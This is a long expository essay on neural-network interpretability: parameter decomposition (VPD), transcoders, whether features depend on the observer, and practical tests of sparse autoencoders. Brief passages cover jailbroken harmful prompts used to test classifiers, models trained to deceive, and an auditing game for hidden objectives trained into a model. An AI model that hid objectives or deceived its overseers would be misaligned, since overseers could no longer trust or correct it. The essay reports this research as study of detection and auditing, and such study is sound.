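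Another query subcomponent responds to verbs such as "is" and "seems". It interacts with one key subcomponent for "it" and another mainly for "there", so the model can recognise phrases such as "it seems" and "there is". The mechanism is crude, since a verb sometimes attends to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence.

A comment on the LessWrong post about *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* points out that VPD would have trouble separating a layer's circuits if many of them were all in use on every token. SAEs face the same problem with dense latents.

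### Different seeds, different subcomponents

If the weights have natural parts, VPD should also find the same parts when it starts from a different seed. Bushnaq and colleagues ran VPD and several transcoders five times each, and compared runs by the average cosine similarity between each item and its closest counterpart.

| What they compared | Average similarity across seeds |
|---|---|
| VPD, directions read ($v$) | 0.52 |
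| VPD, directions written ($u$) | 0.48 |
| VPD, whole subcomponents | 0.28 |
| VPD before training, directions written | 0.13 |
| Transcoders trained on each layer's output | 0.81 |
| Cross-layer transcoders trained on each layer's output | 0.61 |
| Transcoders trained on the model's final output | 0.44 |
| Cross-layer transcoders trained on the model's final output | 0.35 |

The figure for whole subcomponents is low partly because the cosine between two rank-one matrices is the product of the cosines of their two directions. If each pair of directions has a cosine of 0.8, the matrices have a cosine of only 0.64. But the separate directions also agree much less than the latents of ordinary transcoders do. So the method finds a stable number of subcomponents, but mostly not the same ones.

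The training objective may explain the low agreement. VPD is trained on the model's final output, and transcoders trained that way were no more consistent. Matching every layer's output gives training much more information about each latent. Bushnaq and colleagues are not sure that low agreement is a failure. They suggest that a network may have a space of equally good decompositions, all faithful to how it works. If so, the weights would not determine a unique decomposition, just as activations spread over a plane don't determine directions within it.

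A narrower task gave better agreement. In *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, Vigouroux and Sharkey (2026) decomposed the same model on only two prompts, "import numpy as" and "import pandas as", which the model correctly completes with "np" and "pd". One catch-all component per matrix held everything these prompts don't use. Two seeds agreed strongly, especially on the directions that the subcomponents read. Of the 77 subcomponents, 69 also had a strong match when they decomposed the model on each prompt alone.

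This is encouraging, but two short prompts produce only a few activations, and the subcomponents must read from the small space those activations span. That leaves far less room for disagreement than decomposing the whole model would. Vigouroux and Sharkey also warn that their subcomponents are not identical to those from the full data.

### How well the subcomponents reproduce the model

The next table shows how well the language model predicts text when only some of its subcomponents are running. The loss is the average penalty for assigning a low probability to the correct next token. The last column shows how much of the original training the model needed to reach the same loss.

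| What is running | Loss | Equivalent share of training |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All subcomponents, without $\Delta$ | 2.72 | 82% |
| Unimportant subcomponents masked at random | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only subcomponents with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
| Only subcomponents with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

The subcomponents together are almost the same as the model. The few that VPD marks as important on each token approximate it much less closely, and are comparable to the model after about a tenth of its training.

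The decomposition also has limited resistance to adversarial masks. Bushnaq and colleagues measured the KL divergence between the outputs of the masked and original models, which is 0 when the predictions agree. It was 0.83 when the adversary had 20 steps to find the worst mask, 3.8 after 80 steps and 25 after 160. Giving all 50,277 tokens the same probability would produce a divergence of at most 10.8, so after 160 steps the masked model matches the original far less closely than uniform predictions would. The argument against splitting assumes that unimportant subcomponents can be kept or removed in any combination, which is only approximately true of this decomposition.

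Requiring a decomposition to resist adversarial removal of unused subcomponents perfectly would be too strict. Suppose 100 unused subcomponents each add 0.01 or −0.01 to an output at random. Together they typically change it by about 0.1, but an adversary who removes all the negative ones can change it by about 0.5. Such small interference is normal in a network with superposition. Bushnaq and colleagues have no satisfying answer to how much resistance a decomposition needs.

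The adversary also revealed a problem with small circuits. For the sentence "The princess lost her crown", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586 after "lost". A circuit of six subcomponents raised this to 0.895, but the probability fell below 0.0005 when the adversary could switch other subcomponents back on. A circuit of 150 subcomponents kept it at 0.443. The six were enough to produce the word, but they left out the parts of the model that favour other words and the parts that counteract those. The Alignment Forum post on *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* concludes that this casts some doubt on small circuits found by other methods.

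### The comparison with transcoders

When transcoders replaced all four neuron blocks at once, they raised the model's loss more than VPD did with the same number of active parts, under three ways of counting those parts. But the test measured the final output, which VPD was trained to match, while the transcoders were trained to match each layer's output.

Bushnaq and colleagues therefore also trained transcoders on the final output, and VPD's clear lead disappeared. Transcoders trained on the original model's activations raised the loss by as little as 0.18 under the same conditions, compared with 0.32 to 0.42 for VPD. When each transcoder received activations that already contained the errors of earlier ones, the loss rose by about 2.9 to 3.5. Transcoders trained with such errors did well with them and badly without them.

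VPD's increase stayed between 0.32 and 0.42 in every condition. This suggests its subcomponents describe what each block does, while the transcoders had partly learned to compensate for a particular pattern of errors. Some of the advantage comes from VPD's training, which uses random masks to expose it to many kinds of partial replacement. A transcoder trained under equally varied conditions might be more robust too.

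Nearly all the evidence on VPD comes from its developers and their collaborators. Sharkey, for example, worked on both VPD and the targeted version. The largest model anyone has decomposed completely is still the one with 67 million parameters, though the targeted method has been used on a larger one, about the size of GPT-2 Small.

### Networks trained to be separable

Another approach is to build networks that are easy to take apart. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI did this in November 2025 with weight-sparse transformers, in which training forces most weights to be zero. Each neuron then has few connections, so its role is easier to trace, but the network is less capable.

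This loss of ability under weight sparsity suggests that ordinary networks benefit from dense connections, but it does not show that their mechanisms are inseparable. In the example of the three colours, five of the six weights are nonzero, yet the matrix splits into three parts. The two weights of −1/2 could be zero, and the network would still tell single colours apart. But if training left only two nonzero weights, the network could no longer represent all three colours. A network can therefore lose ability under weight sparsity even if it has a good decomposition into parameter components. The loss is better evidence against explaining networks through individual neurons and connections.

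### Real parts or the objective's preference

If the number of subcomponents stays the same when only the capacity changes, that could reflect the network or the losses that VPD minimises. Bushnaq and colleagues describe a theoretical network with 64 circuits, of which only one is active at a time. The circuits form eight groups, and the weights of each group add up to a single rank-one matrix. Without the frequency loss, VPD would not favour 64 subcomponents over eight. With it, 64 is the better answer, which we know is right because the network was designed with 64 circuits. In a language model, nobody knows how strong this loss should be, although a weak one tends to produce fewer subcomponents with mixed meanings.

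VPD's decomposition also depends on the data, even when the weights are the same. Suppose a matrix passes on two numbers unchanged. If only one of the numbers is nonzero in each input, the best decomposition has one subcomponent for each number. If the inputs instead lie along the two diagonals, where the numbers are equal or opposite, the best subcomponents point along the diagonals.

The weights add information that activations lack. If a ReLU follows this matrix, a negative value in its output has no further effect, so the model doesn't need the subcomponent that produces it on that input. This favours one subcomponent per neuron, even when the inputs are spread evenly in all directions and so provide no basis for choosing particular axes for a dictionary.

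As with independent component analysis, the most convincing support would come from a test that the method was not trained to pass. Vigouroux and Sharkey ran such a test on a 12-layer model, taking subcomponents specific to "numpy" and "pandas" and swapping the directions they write. The model then completed "import numpy as" with "pd" and "import pandas as" with "np", while its predictions on most other text hardly changed. They chose two pairs in advance and tried no others. Training does not reward such a swap, so its success is good evidence that these subcomponents carry the association between the names and their abbreviations.

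Bushnaq and colleagues made a less impressive edit, changing one subcomponent so that the model would complete emoticons such as ":)" as a surprised face. Training a small adjustment to the same matrix on 947 examples achieved the same change with fewer side effects. The researchers also admit that they picked a favourable case.

Successful edits are also compatible with more than one decomposition. A subcomponent that responds to "numpy" and outputs "np" will pass the test no matter how the method has divided the rest of the network. Researchers could test whether the division is real by varying the penalties and the training texts and checking whether the same subcomponents return. The disagreement between seeds suggests that most subcomponents of a whole language model would not return.

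## The argument that features depend on the observer

The strength of VPD's penalties affects how many components it finds, just as an SAE's sparsity penalty affects which latents it learns. On the observer-relative view, better methods will not remove this influence, because several decompositions describe a network equally well, and which of them gives its "features" depends on the describer's purpose, expectations and way of scoring descriptions.

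On this argument, many decompositions fail for every purpose, but more than one succeeds, and no further fact about the network determines which of those is correct.

### Real patterns

Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, defended this kind of view about beliefs, starting with a simpler case. He printed grids of 900 dots that showed five black bars with varying amounts of random noise. Listing every dot takes 900 bits. "Five bars, except for the following dots" is shorter if there are few exceptions. Dennett counts a pattern as real if it allows a description shorter than the full list.

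If noise flips a share $p$ of the dots, listing the exceptions takes about $900\,H(p)$ bits, where

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

This comes to 73 bits at 1% noise and 730 at 25%. At 50% it reaches 900, so the bars no longer shorten the description.

Two people can find different real patterns in the same dots. In Dennett's example, Jones uses a simple pattern and tolerates many errors, while Brown finds some order in what Jones treats as noise, which takes more work but gives fewer errors. Both can get rich by betting on the next dot, and Dennett sees no ground for calling only one of their patterns real. Astrologers' patterns fail this test, since nobody has got rich by betting on them. Observers can therefore choose which pattern to use, but only from those that predict well, and which ones do is not up to the observer.

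### The strong feature hypothesis

In *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*, Lewis Smith (2024) argued against the opposite view, that a network computes entirely with directions in activation space, each of which has one meaning that people can understand. If this hypothesis were true, a large enough catalogue of features would describe the network completely. Smith worked on interpretability at Google DeepMind but wrote in his own name.

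Smith doubts that the world divides naturally into simple concepts. For example, "dog" could be a simple concept or a compound of breeds such as "greyhound". He also argues that a direction gets its meaning from how the network uses it. While studying how small Pythia models handle relative clauses, he found latents that seemed to track whether a noun was singular or plural. But the passages that activated them most across the whole dataset suggested narrower roles. The better description may depend on whether one wants to explain relative clauses or the model's behaviour in general.

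His other main argument is that a system can have tacit knowledge. A chess program may choose one move over another because of a search 200 moves deep, without storing the reason anywhere. This is evidence against a complete catalogue of features, but it is not evidence that features depend on the observer, because whether a program stores its reasons does not depend on who observes it.

In a later review of the essay, Smith wrote that he should have called the hypothesis wrong. He now considers one objection fatal to versions that give every feature a meaning: if a model understands a concept by activating a feature, we still have to explain how the feature understands it. This is a good reason not to treat a latent's label as an explanation of how the network recognises something, but it does not show that the network lacks a unique set of directions.

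### What each design counts as a concept

Observers can also build their expectations into an SAE without noticing. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) works out which arrangements of concepts each SAE design can detect. A latent in a ReLU or JumpReLU SAE fires on everything to one side of a flat boundary, so it can isolate a concept only if such a boundary separates that concept from all others. A TopK SAE instead requires concepts to lie at different angles and occupy about the same number of dimensions.

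Suppose that activations form three groups along one line, at distances 1, 2 and 3 from the origin. A single latent can reconstruct all three groups exactly by taking the values 1, 2 and 3, which describes them as one quantity. Three latents that each represent one group can also reconstruct them exactly, but this describes them as three categories. However, a ReLU latent cannot fire on the middle group alone, because its pre-activation at 2 is the average of its pre-activations at 1 and 3. If it is positive at 2, it must also be positive at 1 or 3.

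Hindupur and colleagues ran a similar test in two dimensions, with groups at different distances from the origin. For a group that a straight line could separate, ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs had latents with an F1 score of 1. For a group that no line could separate, the score never exceeded 0.5. A new design called SpaDE, whose latents respond to the distance from learned points, scored 1 on both. In another test, the groups varied in 6 to 126 dimensions, and TopK explained 80% of a group's variance only when it had more active latents than the group had dimensions.

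They conclude that an SAE "determines what can be seen at all". But they also write that its assumptions must match the true structure of the data. That is a realist position, because it implies that each network has a right design, even if nobody knows which. Their scores don't show which view is right, because they defined a concept as a group of points, which suits a method based on distance. Someone who defined a concept as a single quantity would have scored the designs differently.

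The same choice affects what it means to recover a concept manifold. Bhalla and colleagues note that if concepts are directions, a dictionary succeeds when a small group of latents spans the whole manifold. If concepts are points, it succeeds when its latents mark enough places along the manifold to preserve its shape. A circle split among 32 latents could therefore fail the first standard but meet the second.

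### Many explanations of one small network

In a very small network, researchers can count how many explanations pass a given test. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They looked for circuits, which are parts of the network that still give the right answers when everything else is removed, and then for consistent ways to label each neuron in a circuit as a logic gate. They found 85 circuits with an average of 535.8 labellings each, or about 45,500 explanations.

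One circuit can have two labellings even in a smaller network. Let $h_1 = x + y$ and $h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x + y - \tfrac12)$, and let the output be $3h_1 - 4h_2$, where anything above ½ counts as 1.

| Inputs | $h_1$ | $h_2$ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One is 1 | 1 | ½ | 1 |
| Both 1 | 2 | 1½ | 0 |

We can read $h_1$ as OR by testing whether it is at least 1, and $h_2$ as AND by testing whether it is at least 1½. The output is then "OR but not AND". By moving the two thresholds, we can equally read $h_1$ as AND and $h_2$ as OR, and both labellings fit every input.

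An intervention can distinguish the two labellings. Suppose one input is 1, and we replace $h_1$ with 0, its value when both inputs are 0. The output falls from 1 to −2, which counts as 0. The first labelling predicts this, because OR has changed from 1 to 0. The second predicts no change, because AND was already 0. The first labelling also correctly predicts the result of every other exchange of a single neuron's value.

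In experiments by Méloux and colleagues, however, interventions did not identify a unique explanation. For the XOR network, they took two candidate algorithms and searched for neurons that responded to such exchanges exactly as an algorithm predicted. They found 159 perfect matches, some for each algorithm. With many candidate algorithms, widening the hidden layers from two to five neurons raised the median number of perfect matches from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had only one perfect match. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but only up to about four gates.

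These counts probably exaggerate the disagreement. A network may compute XOR in two places, and two explanations that each describe one of them are incomplete but compatible. The circuit test also does not check whether the full network relies on the circuit. Méloux and colleagues suggest a stricter requirement, that an explanation account for all of the network's internal states and justify anything it leaves out. They also consider accepting a non-unique explanation if it lets people predict and control the network's behaviour well enough.

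### Choosing the shortest description

If several dictionaries pass, one could choose the one that gives the shortest description. Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, propose this as an alternative to maximising sparsity. They imagine sending the activations to someone else, with $B$ bits for each active latent's value and $\log_2 D$ bits to identify it among $D$ latents:

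$$\text{length} \approx L_0\,(B + \log_2 D)$$

An SAE for GPT-2 with 25,000 latents, 65 of them active, needs 1,405 bits per token at $B = 7$. Sending all 768 entries of the activation needs 5,376 bits. A dictionary at the other extreme has one latent for every possible text of 128 tokens. Ayonrinde and colleagues calculated that it needs 13,993 bits, but their formula gives about 2,006. They seem to have multiplied the two terms in the bracket instead of adding them. The SAE still has the shortest description, although it is the only one of the three that loses information.

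They also trained SAEs on images of handwritten digits and compared SAEs that had the same reconstruction error. The SAE with the shortest description had latents that resembled pen strokes. Sparser SAEs had latents that resembled whole digits, and denser ones had latents that resembled small fragments of digits.

The answer still depends on the code. Ayonrinde and colleagues consider two features, A and B, that sometimes occur together. A dictionary can have one latent for each, or three latents for "only A", "only B" and "both". The three-latent dictionary is always sparser. Suppose each feature occurs on 10% of tokens and they occur together on 2%. The table gives the average number of bits per token under three codes, all of which transmit the same information.

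| Code | Two latents | Three latents |
|---|---|---|
| Identify each active latent by its number in a dictionary of 10,000 | 2.66 | 2.39 |
| Use a separate efficient code for each latent | 0.938 | 0.946 |
| Use one efficient code for all combinations | 0.931 | 0.931 |

The first code favours three latents, the second favours two and the third favours neither. Ayonrinde and colleagues use a separate code for each latent so that people can understand each one on its own. That purpose is sensible, but it is the describer's and not a property of the network.

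The data also matter. If A and B occurred together on 5% of tokens, three latents would give the shorter description under the second code, at 0.859 bits against 0.938. An observer also can't get a shorter description just by inventing a code for the occasion. Dennett points out that calling a grid "F" looks very short, but a system with names for all possible grids needs 900 bits per name.

The choice of code also affects absorption. In the earlier example of a parent feature and its child, if each feature is coded separately, the true dictionary needs 0.610 bits and the absorbed one 0.544, so minimising description length selects the wrong dictionary, just as maximising sparsity does. If the child is coded only when the parent is present, the true dictionary needs 0.541 bits. Ayonrinde and colleagues suggest tree-shaped dictionaries for this reason, but choosing such a code means expecting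 a hierarchy in advance.

### Features that recur across models

A realist can reply that features have effects and recur in separately trained networks, which would be surprising if they existed only in the observer's interpretation. Interventions such as the earlier swap of "np" and "pd" support the claim that features have effects. But as with the XOR labellings, interventions can rule out some descriptions and still leave more than one.

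Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, looked for recurrence in eight pairs of language models. Activation vectors in different models often have different numbers of entries, so they could not compare decoder vectors directly. Instead, they ran both models on the same text and paired each latent with the one in the other model whose activity was most similar. They then measured the distances between latents within each model. If "king" is close to "queen" and far from "carrot" in one model, the same should hold for their partners in the other.

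Lan and colleagues report high similarity between the middle layers of several pairs of models, using randomly paired latents as a baseline. This is evidence that the paired latents are arranged similarly, not that the dictionaries are identical. Before the comparison, they removed pairs of latents that responded mainly to punctuation, spaces or padding, and kept only pairs whose top five activating tokens shared at least one keyword. The scores therefore give little evidence of how many latents have a counterpart. Lan and colleagues also state that they do not measure whether the latents are true features.

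Shared data could explain much of the similarity. The two Pythia models in the study were trained on the same collection of text, and "king" and "queen" will appear in similar contexts in the training data of any two models trained on English. SAEs can also find latents for common words in networks with random weights, so two untrained networks might have many matching latents too. Lan and colleagues included a suitable control, a comparison with a randomised Pythia-70M. Another would be to compare models trained on very different text and check whether matching latents have the same effects on the output.

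Finding the same features in different models would also not refute the observer-relative view. If Jones and Brown looked at a new grid produced in the same way, each would find his own pattern again. Two SAE designs could likewise each find their own latents in every model. Such recurrence is evidence against the claim that any set of features is as good as any other. Evidence against observer-relativity would have to come from methods with different assumptions finding the same features.

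### Coordinates and rival patterns

The mildest form of observer-relativity resembles a choice of coordinates. The axes of a plane are a convention, so anyone can rotate them and translate every statement from the old axes to the new ones, while the plane itself stays the same. The subspaces that recur across seeds while their latents change would fit this picture. Dennett discusses a similar comparison by the philosopher Donald Davidson, who likened rival accounts of a person's beliefs to the Fahrenheit and Celsius scales.

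Dennett thinks this comparison understates the disagreement. Two accounts can differ in what they leave out as noise and therefore make different predictions, each right in some cases where the other is wrong. Two SAEs could differ in this way if they explain the same share of the variance but leave out different parts of the activation, and then neither could be fully translated into the other.

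A network can also make some axes special. ReLU turns the point (1, −1) into (1, 0), but if it acted along axes rotated clockwise by 45 degrees, it would leave the point unchanged. An observer can choose the axes freely only if the rest of the network treats all directions in the plane alike. Researchers can test this by moving an activation around the plane and watching the output. Gupta and colleagues' experiment with the days of the week is evidence against a free choice there, because the network itself distinguishes seven states.

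The view that features depend on the observer would be hard to defend if methods that split the weights and SAEs with different assumptions all found the same units, and if those units best predicted the effects of interventions under every cost measure. Smith observed in 2024 that the strong feature hypothesis implies such convergence, but he knew of no evidence of convergence even in toy models. Several methods have since recovered nearly all the features in some artificial data, but no comparable agreement has appeared on language models.

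Disagreement among dictionaries is weak evidence that features depend on the observer, because immature methods would also produce it. A defender of the view can also explain away any dictionary's success by saying that another would be better for some other purpose. To make the view testable, a defender would have to produce two dictionaries that reconstruct a network's activations and predict its response to new interventions equally well, though neither can be translated into the other. If better training made one of them consistently more accurate, that pair would no longer support the view.

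## Practical tests and the laboratories' decisions since 2025

A sparse dictionary can be useful even if nobody knows whether its latents are the network's true features. In March 2025, the interpretability team at Google DeepMind published a test of SAEs on a task defined without reference to interpretability. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues reasoned that if SAEs were ever going to help people understand deception in a model, they should already make possible something that simpler methods do not.

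### Detecting harmful requests

The classifiers had to recognise harmful requests using activations from layer 20 of the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. The team added jailbreaks, text meant to trick a model into complying, to some of the harmful prompts. They made other harmful prompts harmless by wrapping them in an instruction such as "How many words are in the following text". They trained the classifiers on 4,046 examples and tested them on 3,850 new ones from different sources, with different jailbreaks and wrappers.

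The researchers expected SAEs to do well on the new data. A linear probe can use every entry of the activation, so it can pick up accidental differences between the harmful and harmless training prompts. A probe limited to a few latents has less opportunity to do so, provided the latents represent the right concepts.

The measure was AUROC, the chance that a classifier gives a random harmful prompt a higher score than a random harmless one. The linear probe reached 1.0 on familiar data and 0.999 on new data. The best single latent scored lower and could not fit even the training data. Probes with about 20 latents did almost perfectly on familiar data but worse on new data, the opposite of what the team had predicted. The post is inconsistent about how much worse they did, since their performance is described as distinctly worse in its summary, but according to its detailed results, five or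 more latents largely close the gap.

The published SAEs had not been trained on the model's side of conversations, so the team trained them further on chat data. This closed about half the gap to the linear probe. Training new SAEs on chat data alone was no better.

Smith and colleagues also trained linear probes on the SAE's reconstruction instead of the original activation. These probes could draw on every latent, but on new data they still scored lower than probes on the original activation, by 0.048 with the original SAE and 0.039 with the one trained on chat. On familiar data, the drop was below 0.003. The SAEs therefore left out some of the information the probes needed for new prompts.

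The team listed four possible causes of the SAEs' poor results:

- Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few of the network's concepts, in which case a probe on a few latents would fail even with a perfect SAE.
- The SAE may have learned the relevant concepts, but not cleanly.
- The dictionary may lack some of the relevant directions.
- The dictionary may represent accidental differences between the datasets as well as it represents the concept, so a sparse probe has no reason to prefer the concept.

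They guessed that several of these causes contributed. Better training could fix unclean or missing latents, but it would not help if the network has no simple representation of harmful intent. They wrote that it is "extremely hard to distinguish between fundamental issues and fixable issues".

The team tried to remove latents that fire very often. An ordinary L0 penalty depends only on the total firing rate, so one latent that fires on 40% of tokens adds as much to it as four that fire on 10% each. The team added the squares of the rates to the penalty, which adds 0.16 for the single latent but only 0.04 for the four together. This eliminated most of the high-frequency latents and made reconstruction slightly worse. But the team could not tell whether it had fixed a defect, suppressed meaningful directions or merely split each obscure latent into several equally obscure ones.

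### Probing on 113 datasets

A single task may suit SAEs badly, but in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested SAE probes on 113 classification tasks, from grammar to whether a headline appeared on a newspaper's front page. For each task, they chose the method that did best on validation data, as a practitioner might. When they added SAE probes to five ordinary methods, they chose an SAE probe on 14 tasks, and the average test score fell slightly.

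Kantamneni and colleagues expected SAEs to help mainly when a good probe is hard to learn. They therefore tested probes with as few as two training examples, with one class made rare, with up to half of the labels flipped, and on data that differed from the training data. SAE probes gave no overall advantage in any of these conditions.

A latent described as "mentions of living rooms" recognised English sentences containing "living room" with an AUROC of 0.99, but this fell to 0.64 when the sentences were in French, because the latent does not fire on the French phrase. The description was too broad. The network may well have a separate feature for the English phrase, so this failure is evidence more against the description than against the dictionary.

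Better baselines also explained an earlier success. Researchers at Anthropic had reported a slight advantage for SAE probes when they took each latent's highest value across the prompt. When Kantamneni and colleagues repeated this on 60 datasets, the share on which SAE probes won rose from 2.2% to 19.6%. It fell to 8.7% when they also let the ordinary probe learn which tokens to use.

If immature methods were the problem, newer SAEs should do better. Kantamneni and colleagues compared eight designs published between October 2023 and December 2024, the latest being Matryoshka SAEs. Newer designs scored slightly higher on probing, but the trend was not statistically significant. Chanin found such tests noisy, so this result doesn't rule out small gains, but it shows that better reconstruction had not brought a large improvement in probing.

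### Steering and unlearning

In the steering benchmark *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), a language model rates each output from 0 to 2 for fluency, for following the user's instruction and for including a chosen concept. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, while a single 0 makes the score 0.

In steering, asking the model to include the concept scored 0.894 on average. Adding the difference between the average activations with and without the concept scored 0.239, SAE latents scored 0.165, and the direction of a linear probe scored 0.098. SAEs beat linear probes at steering, although probes usually do better at detection. A direction can separate two groups of activations well without being one that the model uses to produce its output.

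AxBench also tested concept detection, where difference-in-means had an AUROC of 0.942 and SAE latents 0.695. Choosing the latents with labelled examples instead of automatic descriptions raised the SAE score to 0.917. Most of the gap therefore came from choosing the wrong latent when the dictionary usually contained a much better one.

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) followed this up in *Steering LLMs?*, a partial rebuttal of AxBench. They replaced the automatic descriptions with tags that users had attached to posts on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer forums. For each latent, they computed the share of a post's tokens on which it fired and checked how well this share predicted each tag. They kept up to 50 of the best matches and steered Gemma 2 9B with them. With tags from several of the forums, steering scored below prompting but about as high as AxBench's reference score for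 LoRA, a method that fine-tunes a model by training small additions to its weights.

AxBench starts with a concept and looks for a matching latent, whereas Jørgensen and Hansen started with the latents that best matched any available tag. They also tuned the steering strength separately for each latent, while AxBench used one strength for all. Their experiment shows that some latents steer well when labelled correctly, but not that a dictionary will contain a good latent for a concept chosen in advance. Prompting also scored higher with the forum tags than with the automatic descriptions, perhaps because the tags are simpler. Jørgensen and Hansen add that the comparison with prompting is uneven because developers train chat models to follow instructions.

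Unlearning is the attempt to remove knowledge from a model. Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024), in *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models*, tried to suppress knowledge about biological weapons by fixing the values of related latents. According to Kantamneni and colleagues, this worked less well than existing methods. *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* (2025) argues that fixing the latents only under certain conditions does work. Researchers have continued to develop the approach, for example in *Test-Time Unlearning via Sparse Autoencoder* (2026).

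### Whether a perfect dictionary would win

Samuel Marks, an interpretability researcher, objected that the DeepMind experiment tested whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on only a few concepts, which is not a claim about SAEs. Even if an SAE split activations into understandable latents with nothing missing, he argued, a probe on a few of them might not generalise better than an ordinary probe. He thought a fairer test would have people read the latents' descriptions and decide which ones the classifier may use.

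A probe that uses a few latents from a perfect dictionary could still do worse than a linear probe if a concept depends on many features. Suppose a network represents 100 independent, normally distributed features along perpendicular directions, and people call a request harmful when the sum of all 100 is above average. A linear probe can add up all 100 features and classify every request correctly, while a probe with 20 perfect latents is right only about 65% of the time. Harmful intent in Gemma cannot depend equally on so many features, since about 20 latents were nearly enough to detect it on familiar data, but other concepts might.

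A commenter on *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, a post by Kantamneni and Engels, gave another reason why a probe on a few SAE latents might do worse than an ordinary probe. The post's main experiments used one layer for every task, and a network may have no feature for the concept at that layer. An ordinary probe can still combine many weakly related features, which a probe on a few latents cannot do.

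The network's concept may also differ slightly from the one in the labels. A commenter on the post by Smith and colleagues pointed out that an SAE could find the network's own version of "harmful intent" and still score worse than a probe trained on the benchmark's version. The commenter suggested testing whether SAEs can predict the model's behaviour, such as whether it will refuse a request. This would be closer to the dipole test for EEG, because it would compare latents with something the network does rather than with labels people chose.

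Linear probes are not always safer than SAEs. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) argues that both fail on new combinations of known concepts, and recommends improving sparse coding rather than returning to probes. The earlier example of three colours in a plane shows how a probe can fail. Suppose we train a probe to detect red, with "red and green" as the positive example and "green and blue" as the negative one. The line halfway between these two activations passes through "red and blue", so the probe cannot determine whether that combination contains red, while a sparse code that allows two colours at a time can.

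Neel Nanda, who leads the DeepMind team, replied to Marks that the probing experiment was only one of his reasons for losing confidence in SAEs. Several other practical tests had also failed, and SAEs had turned out to be prone to absorption, to miss features, and to have latents that often fail to fire when they should. To him, the few successes seemed narrow or contrived. He would have accepted SAE probes that did slightly worse than linear ones, but he took the large gap as a sign that SAEs had not found the right concepts, either because harmful intent isn't a true concept of the model or because the SAEs were bad.

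Marks agreed that poor reconstruction and unclear latents count against SAEs in particular. But when a method from outside interpretability outperforms them, he thinks people should become less confident in interpretability as a whole. He counts linear probes among these outside methods if people use them only as classifiers. Arthur Conmy, another member of the DeepMind team, replied that he had become less optimistic about interpretability more broadly.

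Nanda's argument from several failures is reasonable, but the failures are not fully independent. He and Rajamanoharan also worked on the study of 113 datasets, and Conmy worked on the unlearning study. The main probing and steering results also rely on Gemma Scope, a collection of JumpReLU SAEs from 2024. JumpReLU was among the designs that missed almost all the features in Korznikov and colleagues' easier artificial test, so a weakness in JumpReLU could have contributed to several of the failures. It is unlikely to explain them all, because Kantamneni and colleagues repeated their core experiments on Llama 3.1 8B with TopK SAEs.

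### Where dictionaries helped

SAEs have been more successful at finding things that researchers had not thought to look for. While preparing their experiment, Smith and colleagues noticed that a latent for question marks separated harmless prompts from harmful ones very well, because only the harmless dataset contained questions. They corrected this and other formatting differences before the final comparison. This also helped the linear probe, which could otherwise have relied on those differences.

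Kantamneni and colleagues found errors in CoLA, a well-known dataset of sentences labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical. One latent often fired on ungrammatical sentences that were labelled grammatical. In a sample of 1,000 sentences, the majority vote of three language models differed from 25% of the labels. On the mislabelled sentences, this latent was more accurate than an ordinary probe. In another dataset, the best latents for recognising text by ChatGPT responded mainly to punctuation, because the AI texts ended in a full stop more often than the human ones.

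Kantamneni and colleagues later used ordinary probes to find both problems, by looking at the texts that activated the probes most strongly. But Kantamneni and Engels report in their post that the problems were considerably easier to find with SAEs, because tools for browsing latents already exist. They also expect the ordinary method to miss an accidental cue if it is only the second or third most important cue.

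The same pattern appears in work by Marks and others. In one experiment, they removed gender bias from a classifier of professions by deleting latents that people judged to be about gender, without using any labelled examples of gender. A simpler method, deleting gendered words from the text, later worked well too. Marks still thinks deleting latents is promising when nobody can collect data that separate the wanted cue from the unwanted one. SAEs also helped in an auditing game, in which teams try to discover a hidden objective that other researchers have trained into a model. Searching the training data by meaning was a good alternative in that game.

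These successes are weak evidence that networks have a sparse linear basis. A latent for question marks can expose a faulty dataset even if the network has no basic unit for question marks. In the discussion of the DeepMind post, one participant compared SAEs to clustering algorithms, which can give a useful first impression of data but often draw boundaries in odd places. Marks agreed and said he had always used SAEs this way.

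### Decisions at the laboratories

Google DeepMind's team announced it would deprioritize fundamental research on SAEs, at least in the short term. It planned to study how models differ from one another, models deliberately trained to deceive, and models that reason at length before they answer. The team speculated that the field had invested too much in SAEs, but it kept them as a tool and did not advise everyone to stop working on them. It said it might return to SAEs if someone made significant progress on their core problems. The laboratory later described its approach to interpretability as pragmatic and released Gemma Scope 2, a new collection of sparse dictionaries.

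Other laboratories have published work on a range of methods. Anthropic published its work on cross-layer transcoders in the same month as DeepMind's announcement. Conmy called that work exciting but saw "a lot of ifs" before such methods would be of direct value for safety. In 2024, Gao and colleagues at OpenAI studied how SAEs improve with size, and they later developed weight-sparse transformers. Goodfire has released SAEs selected partly for how well they steer models, and has also developed parameter decomposition. However, a laboratory may not have abandoned one method just because some of its researchers published work on another.

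A laboratory's decision about priorities is weak evidence about how networks represent information, because it also depends on the laboratory's goals, the resources each method needs and the available alternatives. DeepMind's team wanted methods useful for safety, and linear probes took little compute and were nearly perfect on its chosen task. The team could have made the same decision under any of the four explanations. Suppose, for illustration, that a team had an 80% chance of giving up SAEs if networks had no sparse basis, and a 60% chance if they had one that current SAEs miss. Someone who considered the two equally likely beforehand should then raise the probability of "no sparse basis" only from 50% to 57% on learning that the team had given up SAEs.

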